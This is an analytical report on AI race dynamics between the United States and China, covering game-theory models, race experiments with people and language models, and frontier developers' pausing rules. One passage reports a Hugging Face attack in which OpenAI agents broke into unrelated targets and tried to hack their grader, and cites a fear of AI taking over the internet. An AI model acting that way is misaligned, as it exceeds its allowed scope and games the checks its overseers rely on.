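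The leader pauses because racing would gain it little. It has a 95% chance of winning if both pause and an 82% chance if it pauses alone. For the follower, racing while the leader pauses raises the chance of winning from 5% to 18%, which is worth the risk unless it is very afraid of losing control.

Bessent seems to have had subversion in mind when he said that the Chinese would not pause, but it is much safer than a race. The follower wins 18% of the time and loses control in 15% of those cases, so the total risk of losing control is under 3%, compared with 15% if both race. With a gap of 0.6, the follower would win only about 1% of the time, and the total risk would fall to about 0.2%. On these assumptions, the leader is right to accept a higher chance of losing the race.

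A lead can also prevent a joint pause. At C = 2, two evenly matched states could both pause if they trusted each other, but with a gap of 0.3, the follower would race even if it were certain that the leader had paused. Reducing the winner's advantage to W = 0.7 lowers the value of C at which the follower stops racing from 3.9 to about 2.5. Doubling the uncertainty σ to 0.2 lowers the follower's threshold to about 1.9, because a follower that is unsure what it takes to win gains less from racing.

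The model's weakest assumption is that a state that pauses can still win the race and, if it does, will have perfectly safe AI. Pausing in this sense is closer to careful development than to stopping. If a year of extra safety work reduced the risk only from 15% to 12%, the leader would have much less reason to slow down. The 15% figure is loosely based on expert surveys, in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

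Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would make a joint pause more likely. As evidence they cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their evidence shows growing concern, but opening a safety institute is a very small sacrifice for a government compared with giving up a lead.

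### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

The argument "We can't pause, because the Chinese won't" describes a prisoner's dilemma if each side would do better by racing whatever the other did, even though both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side would rather pause if the other did, and races only because it fears that the other will. An agreement to pause needs penalties in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side has a reason to cheat. In a trust dilemma, each side only needs to be sure that the other has paused.

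A model from the research organisation RAND shows what separates the two. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two identical countries choose once, at the same time, between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that develops normally while its rival accelerates has a chance x of coming first, which is less than one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

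(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. Accelerating alone is then worth 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2. If the shared cost is below 2, both countries accelerate regardless of what each expects the other to do. If it is above 2, they are in a trust dilemma, where a joint slowdown and a race are both stable.

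Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will keep accelerating until they agree on how large the risks are and can check on each other. This follows partly because, in their model, a single accelerating country creates the full danger, so holding back does nothing to reduce it once a rival has accelerated. If two reckless projects were more dangerous than one, a country would still have some reason for restraint. The model also cannot show what an American lead would change, because its countries are identical and none is ahead.

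A blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, takes on the claim directly. It answers the commentator Hunter Ash, who wrote that the logic of deterrence fails for AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In the post's model, neither side gains anything if both pause, and if they race, the winner loses control of its AI with some probability. The race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once that probability passes

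1 / (1 + k)

where k is how many times worse doom is than winning is good. If the two are equally large, the threshold is 50%, as Ash thought. If doom is nine times as bad, it is 10%, a risk that Amodei and Elon Musk have both said they consider realistic. One commenter objected that leaders might count on a victorious AI to extend their own lives, which would make winning worth much more to them and push the threshold back up.

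According to the post, a side that expects to win may prefer a joint race to a joint pause. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning, losing is as bad as winning is good, and doom is nine times as bad as losing. The leader then prefers that both race if the chance of doom is below about 6%. The follower would prefer that both pause, whatever the chance of doom.

This looks like the opposite of Roussel and colleagues' finding that a developer with a comfortable lead pauses. The results differ because their leader can pause and still win, whereas in the post a pause means that nobody builds superintelligence, so the leader gives up a win it expects. A company that delays a release for a month of testing is closer to the situation Roussel and colleagues describe, while a government considering a treaty against superintelligence is closer to the one in the post. A larger American lead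 is therefore a better argument for longer testing than for thinking that Washington would agree to stop.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) also see a trust dilemma, but for a different reason. They argue that states would race for superintelligence only if they believed it would give the winner a decisive military advantage. But racing to build something that powerful would be extremely dangerous, because losing control of it would be catastrophic and a rival about to lose the race might attack to prevent defeat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

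On this view, it is hard for a lead to be both large and safe. If China can steal American research, the lead stays small. If it can't, it has more reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the United States finishes developing its AI. This is a serious problem for people who expect a decisive advantage, as Aschenbrenner does. The problem is much less serious if AI brings economic and military gains that a rival can live with, because China would be unlikely to risk a war to avoid being a few months behind in software.

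### How people play the race

These models assume that each side calculates its interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. Pairs of online participants played companies in a race. In each round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending with each further round. Participants could see their opponent's previous move and both positions.

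The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or each player won half of that in a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all its earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. These rules make a small lead very valuable. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a player can win the whole prize by making a single unsafe move, with only a 10% risk of a setback even when the maximum is 90%.

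The two main predictions failed. Participants made about as many unsafe moves with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their appetite for risk in a separate task did not predict how they played. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the clearest was that players imitated their opponents. When a player was level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 80% higher if the opponent had just made one.

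The experiment is fair evidence that people copy a rival's risks, but its evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that a lead makes people careful, is thin. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe move themselves, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Unsafe moves also put people ahead, so it is hard to tell whether a lead changes behaviour or results from it. Fernández Domingos and Han themselves warn against treating these patterns as causal.

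### How language models play it

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Human players averaged 56%, but individual people varied far more than repeated runs of most models did.

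The models also differed in how much the maximum risk affected their choices. Gemini 3 Flash always played unsafe when the maximum risk was 10%, but its rate of unsafe play fell to 72% when the risk was 60% and to 54% when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 almost always played unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never did at the highest. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 12% to 15% of the time at every risk level.

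Adding companies had no consistent effect. In games with three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. The payoffs changed along with the number of companies, so these results do not refute the prediction that more competitors mean more danger.

Being behind affected one of these two models. Without any added description of its character, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano made them 84% to 87% of the time in every position. Instructions had a much larger effect than position, since describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models that took this test.

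It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model that was not one of the seven models. It recalled the rules 97% of the time, but worked out the effect of a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. Larger models would probably do better. Even so, results that depend this much on a line of instructions are poor evidence of what human executives would do.

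### From the game to companies and states

A laboratory game can show whether people who face certain payoffs behave as a theory predicts, for example by copying a rival's unsafe move. The rules gave players some reason to do this, since they lost 0.4 units in any round when their opponent made an unsafe move, and that move took the opponent half a step further than a safe one. Executives plausibly feel the same pull when a competitor releases a model after little testing.

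The experiments leave out shared disaster, the part of the problem that matters most to the theorists. Only a winner could suffer a setback, and it lost only its own money. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues, a disaster hits everyone, which is why a follower might hold back and let the leader win. These experiments could not test whether followers do this or whether players who are far ahead agree to stop, but an experiment with a shared disaster could.

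The participants also knew exactly how far ahead they were and how much risk each move added, whereas developers can only estimate their lead from public models, and experts disagree widely about the chance of losing control. A company's board, investors, safety staff and lawyers might also slow down or speed up its decisions, and a government has to consider elections and its armed forces. The percentages from these games therefore do not apply to OpenAI or the Chinese government. Imitation is the result most worth checking against real conduct, by seeing whether developers cut their testing after a rival does.

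## How long a lead lasts when the leader slows down

A leader that slows down while its follower carries on loses part of its lead every month. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a plan for slower AI development on September 12, 2026, in which he argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down by more, he argued, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. A lead of several months could allow less than several months of extra safety work, or much more, depending on how the follower makes its progress and what it would do after catching up.

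### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke into targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable group with goals just as far from what its developers intended could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

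His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Parts of this would be legally difficult without government support.
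3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

The Chinese follower limits the second step most. Letting evaluators in costs little speed, and a working global agreement would slow the follower too.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Today's models are worth studying, and he believes "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. He also expects coordinated pacing to leave the American lead intact. These hopes are hard to reconcile with his limit, because an American lead of four to seven months does not cover a year or two, and a leader that slows by its whole lead has none left. Part of his answer is to hold the follower back. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports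 that he also asked Washington for much the same chip controls as Anthropic had proposed in May.

### The arithmetic of spending a lead

A simple sum shows what the limit implies. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and both sides can progress equally fast. The leader drops to a fraction s of full speed, while the follower stays at full speed. The follower then gains 1 − s months of progress every month, so the lead lasts

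L / (1 − s) months

Over that time the leader also slips 1 − s months a month behind its own full-speed schedule. The total delay is

(1 − s) × L / (1 − s) = L

An eight-month lead therefore buys eight months of delay, whether the leader stops completely or slows only slightly.

The result changes if the follower depends on the leader. Suppose a share d of the follower's progress comes from copying, and that this share slows down along with the leader. The follower's speed is then (1 − d) + ds, and it gains on the leader by only (1 − d)(1 − s) months a month. The delay becomes

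L / (1 − d)

If half of the follower's progress is copied, the delay doubles to 16 months.

| Leader's speed | Lead lasts (d = 0) | Delay (d = 0) | Lead lasts (d = 0.5) | Delay (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 16 months |
| Half speed | 16 months | 8 months | 32 months | 16 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 32 months | 8 months | 64 months | 16 months |

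An eight-month lead would last the year that Amodei wants only if a third of the follower's progress came from copying the leader. For the lead to last two years, the share would have to be two thirds. A four-month lead would need that same two-thirds share to last one year.

The leader's speed matters if the danger is close. Suppose rivals copy nothing and the worrying capability is six months away at full speed. At three-quarters speed, the leader reaches it in eight months, a delay of two months that leaves most of its lead unused. At half speed, it takes 12 months, a delay of six. A leader that takes Amodei's six-to-12-month warning seriously would have to slow down sharply to use its lead in time.

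The formula for copying probably overstates how long the lead would last. A follower can keep learning from models the leader has already released, so its copying need not slow down until it has nearly caught up. If the leader stopped completely, the follower might still catch up after eight months and only then drop to half speed, which would make it harder for the follower to pull away.

The value of L is also uncertain. The calculation requires a forecast of how long the follower will take to catch up, but most estimates, as scaling01 notes, measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. These two figures are equal only if both sides advance at the same steady rate. Steady progress is doubtful if AI is speeding up its own development, and in that case a leader that gave up eight months might never regain them.

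### How much of the follower's progress is copied

*America First*, a newsletter essay, points out a tension between two popular claims about China, that Chinese developers make progress by copying American models and that they would overtake American companies if those companies slowed down. If the first claim is largely true, American companies could slow the whole world's progress by slowing their own, without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and asks for measurements of how much of each foreign release depends on public American models.

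No one has yet measured how much of the followers' progress comes from the leaders' work. The main evidence that the share is high is Anthropic's accusation of distillation, which concerns millions of exchanges with American models, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Followers also copy ideas, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes replicating the leaders' innovations as one way for developers with little computing power to keep up.

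However, Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told DW that much of the success of Moonshot's Kimi came from talent, infrastructure and money. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* adds that China leads in electric cars, solar panels and 5G, and that its government has often moved capital quickly towards goals it considers strategic. A country can stop being a follower after many years, so even if Chinese developers rely heavily on copying today, they would not necessarily do so after American companies slowed down.

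Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage is computing power, about nine times China's, and that the few months' lead in research matters less. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The American company could then slow to about 53% of full speed and still match the Chinese company's pace.

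Yet Chinese models have kept up with American ones since 2023 and have recently gained on them. If Chinese research alone runs at 53% of the American speed, as Parrack estimates, something else must account for the other 47%. Copying is an obvious candidate, and 47% is close to the half assumed in the table. Better methods could explain some of it, and the estimate of 1.9 is rough. But the calculation suggests that if American developers cut off the copying, they could run at about half speed for a long time without losing their lead. Parrack lists time to secure American models against copying and theft as one of the benefits of pacing.

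*America First* suggests that companies could also prevent some copying by releasing models more slowly while still developing them at full speed internally. However, this would not reduce the danger from models that escape control before release.

### If the follower would stop too

In this calculation, the leader has to speed up again when its lead runs out. That is true only if the follower would keep racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines the alternative in a model where two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time.

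Each firm chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, full speed. Its capability is the total of its past progress. The frontier, A, is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. A safety threshold, X, marks how much capability safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full speed. Danger depends on the distance between them:

D = A − X

There is no risk at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or rate of disasters, stays the same or rises as D grows. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because the existing model stays above the threshold until safety catches up.

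Until a disaster, each firm earns a profit of

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is larger than β, so both firms gain if they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a follower races to catch up, while the leader may race to some distance above the threshold and then pauses until either its rival or safety catches up. Once level, the firms race if they are below the threshold and advance at speed g if they are on it. If they are slightly above it, they wait. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting for safety would take too long.

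Which pattern can last depends on the hazard of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single average rate.

| Hazard of racing | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent joint pacing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

The lower limit is the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing together. If the hazard is smaller than that, even a firm whose rival would cooperate does better by racing. The upper limit is the growth a firm gives up by pacing alone against a rival that never slows. If the hazard is larger than that, a firm does better by slowing down even against such a rival, at least for a while. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

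Between the limits, the firms are in a trust dilemma. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader with a small lead is exactly at the threshold. If its rival always races, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing at once, and 0.3396, about 1.5% less, by slowing until the rival catches up and then racing. If the rival will start pacing once it catches up, the leader does better by slowing down, even though it loses its whole lead.

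A leader may still race a little before it pauses. If the hazard starts near zero at the threshold and grows with distance, the first steps above it bring extra profit at little risk. Each further step raises the danger and lengthens the wait for safety to catch up, until the danger outweighs the profit and the leader stops. If the hazard instead jumped straight to a fixed level at the threshold, stopping later would have no advantage over stopping immediately, so the leader would either pause at once or race forever.

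This account is more hopeful than Amodei's, because a leader can safely use up its lead if the follower also fears the disaster. It also means that American companies need to know what a Chinese developer would do after catching up, as well as how soon it could catch up. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Singer expects that position may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

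Fudenberg and Koh write mainly about companies, though they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The firms in their model have the same top speed and care only about profit. A government that expected military dominance from winning would accept more danger than these firms would. The model also assumes that safety improves at the same rate however much the firms spend on it, so it leaves out one of the main things a real company could do with extra time, which is to invest in making its AI safer.

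With faster safety research, firms would give up less by slowing down. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example lowers the two limits from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms would pace at a fifth of the previous hazard. But if they delay until the frontier is too far above the threshold, the leader prefers to race forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and expose it to danger in the meantime.

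### Models that rivals cannot see

Firms can pace together only if each would notice the other speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider firms that keep each new model internal for a fixed period before deploying it. A firm that breaks the pace can then race unseen for that whole period. If it hides its models for h months, its secret lead grows to

h × (1 − g) months

If g = 0.5, a developer that kept its progress secret for six months would gain a three-month lead before its rival could react. By the same calculation, Anthropic would have hidden three weeks of extra progress by keeping Mythos Preview internal for six weeks.

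If the hazard is below the lower limit, the firms cannot sustain pacing, however quickly they reveal their models. If it is above the upper limit, they can sustain pacing however long they wait to reveal them. Between the two limits, they can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough, and joint racing remains possible regardless of the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through the embedded evaluators in Amodei's first step. This only works if the rival learns what the evaluators find. A confidential report to the company or its government would improve safety in other ways but would not reassure a competitor in Hangzhou. Disclosure also conflicts with the case for secrecy, because a leader that hides its best model to prevent copying gives its rivals less reason to believe it has slowed down. Evaluators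 could ease this conflict by reporting how capable a model is without revealing its answers or the methods behind it.

### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate the effect of competition using a model in which three developers divide their computing power among serving customers, improving capabilities and researching safety. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the developers race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they all follow a rule that sets the same research share for each of them, chosen for their joint benefit, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

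Each developer in the race moves faster because it wants to win a commercial prize and because it bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. If the contest for the prize is removed first, over 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk disappears. But this share depends on the order of removal, because a developer that ignores part of the danger also finds the prize more tempting. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

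These shares illustrate how rivalry could work rather than measure it. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research. By construction, the contest explains whatever the other forces do not. If the period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest fits.

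The same numbers give a rough estimate of how much a leader could reduce the risk by using its lead to slow down. In Gan's baseline, each month of safety research cuts the remaining danger by about 8%. If the whole delay came before the dangerous period and added no danger, eight months would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 50%, and 16 months would lower it to about 30%. Whether the follower copies the leader could therefore matter as much as whether the leader slows down at all. But the calculation assumes that a follower that caught up would be no more dangerous than the leader it replaced.

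When only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gains much less safety than it would from a common rule. Gan expects little from the accord that six American AI and chip companies signed at the White House on September 29, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

Full openness has the opposite effect in this model. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. The copying formula gives a similar result in the extreme case. As d approaches 1, the time a leader can delay without being overtaken grows without limit, because the follower cannot advance alone. Real publication is much less open, since companies keep some research private and release the rest late. Gan notes that their findings also reach foreign rivals. An American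 company that published everything while Chinese companies published only part of their research would shrink its lead without ending the race.

### What ordinary safety rules cost

Most safety rules require much less than pacing. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) estimates the cost of laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous capabilities and report serious findings. Alexander starts with the budgets of two nonprofits that do such tests, about $5 million and $15 million a year, and allows $25 million for OpenAI to do the same. That is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion or more it would cost to train GPT-6. People at AI companies told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the cost closer to 1%. Outside audits and devices that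 report where chips are might add another 1%.

On these figures, safety rules would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so the rules would shorten that lead by three to six days. Selling advanced chips to China could cut the advantage to about twofold, which would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months on the same scale.

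The comparison with chip sales holds even if the estimate is far off. If safety rules cost ten times as much as Alexander thinks, they would still take one or two months off the lead. Kaplan revealed that outsiders have typically overestimated the computing power behind Anthropic's models, so the figure for training costs may well be too high. If so, testing would be a larger share of the cost of each training run. The time testing takes is a bigger uncertainty than its cost. If work on the next model had to wait for the results, a month of tests could use up a month of the lead, however little the tests cost.

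Some rules could lengthen the lead. For example, SB 53 makes companies describe how they protect unreleased weights, which may help keep out Chinese spies. But Alexander's estimate does not cover a pause or a cap on the speed of research, so it supports Amodei's first step much better than his second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei argued in November that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

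### A lead in what, and slower than what

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, objects in *The Race to What?* (2026) that Amodei never defines the lead that is supposed to set the limit. He asks which capabilities it covers, how large it is and how long it would last. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories. Building drones also takes minerals, engineers and supply chains, not just a better model. Bauschard would count only differences that change what one side can do to the other, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks that the other cannot detect or repair.

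Whether the United States has time to slow down can depend on how its lead is measured. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls slowing down self-sabotage, partly because China already leads in open-weight models. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. By that measure, the United States has no lead to use up. It leads by years in computing power and by about four months in hacking.

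Bauschard's objection is a good reason not to use Amodei's limit as a single number for all AI development, but it matters less for decisions about one dangerous capability. A company deciding how long it can hold back a model that is good at hacking can look at the lead in hacking and ignore download counts. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of treating AI as uncontrollable at home and obedient in Chinese hands. This is less fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei warns that Chinese projects could lose control of AI before he discusses what they could do if they kept it.

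How much a company has slowed is as hard to define as how far ahead it is. Leicht and Singer note that the industry has no agreed standard for paced development. A standard could limit what models can do, how much computing power goes into research, or how a company divides its resources between running current models and building new ones. These limits would slow progress by very different amounts. In Gan's model, a developer that halves the share of its computing power used for research finishes in about 22 months instead of 18, because its total computing power keeps growing. It could truthfully report that it had halved this share, even though it was still moving at about four fifths of its former speed.

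## Company rules that make a pause depend on rivals

Most large American developers have published safety frameworks, and in several of them, how cautious a company must be depends partly on what its rivals do. None of the clauses about rivals names China, and the first relevant rival is usually another American company.

### Anthropic's promise before and after February 2026

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It would stop development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures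 that keep the risk acceptable. The commitment did not ordinarily depend on what rivals did.

The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely. From October 2024, a footnote also let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that this was Anthropic's fault.

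Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the general promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For AI that can automate research, for example, the industry-wide standard is that developers should make a strong argument that even groups backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and publish what it finds.

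The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8. An appendix lists three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment for as long as that takes, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
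- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, it will do at least as much to reduce risk as they do, and will delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

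These commitments don't cover what people usually mean by a race, in which a careless rival is close behind. In that case, Anthropic has no written duty to delay, but Anthropic (2026) said in a note on its April update that it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

The duties to delay also cover only models that can automate AI research, because that is how Anthropic defines "highly capable". A model counts if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI has probably doubled the pace of progress, so that two years of normal progress happen in one, and the speed-up looks likely to continue. If normal progress multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by nine each year, doubled progress multiplies it by 81. Anthropic made this second test harder to meet in July by requiring that the new pace also be double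 the fastest sustained progress the company saw before AI contributed much to research. A model that excelled only at hacking would not trigger either duty. Anthropic promises some safeguards against biological misuse whatever its rivals do, but it does not promise to pause.

Anthropic has a duty to wait only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, and competitors keep their best models secret. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. So the less an American or Chinese rival reveals, the less likely Anthropic is to have to wait.

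Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) sets extra requirements if the company thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk and uses this argument to justify continuing. The company must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body meant to keep the company to its public mission) must all approve the decision. If Anthropic cited Chinese competition as a reason to continue, it would therefore have to give some account of the Chinese competitors' models and safeguards.

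Anthropic does not define "competitor", "soon" or "significant lead" in the appendix. Read literally, OpenAI and DeepSeek count equally.

### The other American frameworks

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards for that type of risk. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The clause applies to frontier developers in any country.

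This clause may not last, because OpenAI began rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face attack, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI was still using the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

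In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommends some measures to the whole industry because they would do society much less good if only one developer took them. The company warns that whether it adopts these measures may depend on whether other developers do. The framework does not name any country or specify the size of a lead.

Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model whose risk it judged critical. A model meets that standard only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe that Meta could not prevent, so it would not qualify if people could already do the same damage with a rival's model. Chinese open-weight models are especially relevant to this test because anyone can download them.

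xAI's August 2025 framework relies on test scores, such as how often a model answers dangerous questions. It allows exceptions for models whose expected benefits outweigh the risk, for instance if a model good at hacking would help defenders more than attackers. That exception does not depend on what competitors do, although a company in a hurry could stretch it just as easily.

### Stopping rules in China

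Chinese developers have put much less in writing. The clearest Chinese stopping rule comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025 sorts models into three zones. Developers can release green-zone models normally, should restrict yellow-zone models and add safeguards, and should suspend development, deployment or both for red-zone models. A model's zone depends on the danger it poses, regardless of what rival developers are doing.

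On paper, this is stricter than Anthropic's current policy. But Shanghai AI Laboratory is not among China's leading AI companies, and its framework does not bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. In Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu signed international commitments not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below set thresholds. As of late 2025, neither Zhipu nor the other leading Chinese companies had published thresholds of their own.

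The lack of Chinese rules can weaken the American ones. Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors applies only if the company has strong evidence that all relevant competitors are careful. The duty might not apply if even one Chinese company near the frontier published no safety case.

### Three developers and four rules

Suppose the leading American developer is two weeks ahead of an American rival and six months ahead of a Chinese one. All three will reach the same dangerous capability, and none has adequate safeguards. The table shows what happens if all three adopt the same rule, using simplified versions of the real rules.

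| Rule | American leader | American rival | Chinese follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop until safeguards are ready | Pauses | Pauses two weeks later | Pauses six months later |
| Stop only with a significant lead | Continues, because the rival is close | Continues, because it has no lead | Continues, because it has no lead |
| Stop if the others stop | Waits for the others | Waits for the others | Waits for the others |
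| Lower safeguards if a rival releases without them | Must have full safeguards at first | Must have full safeguards at first | Could lower everyone's standard by releasing without them |

Under the lead rule, neither American company pauses, although both are six months ahead of China. Without an American rival, the leader would have to stop, but not for the full six months. If it considered three months the smallest significant lead, its duty would end after it had stopped for three months or run at half speed for six.

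A rule to stop if the others stop is circular, because three companies that all adopt it would comply whether all of them paused or none did. If one of the three has no such rule and keeps going, the other two have no duty to pause. This is the trust dilemma from the game theory models, written into company rules. Anthropic's actual commitment is somewhat better because it depends on evidence of strong safety measures, which a competitor could produce without waiting for anyone.

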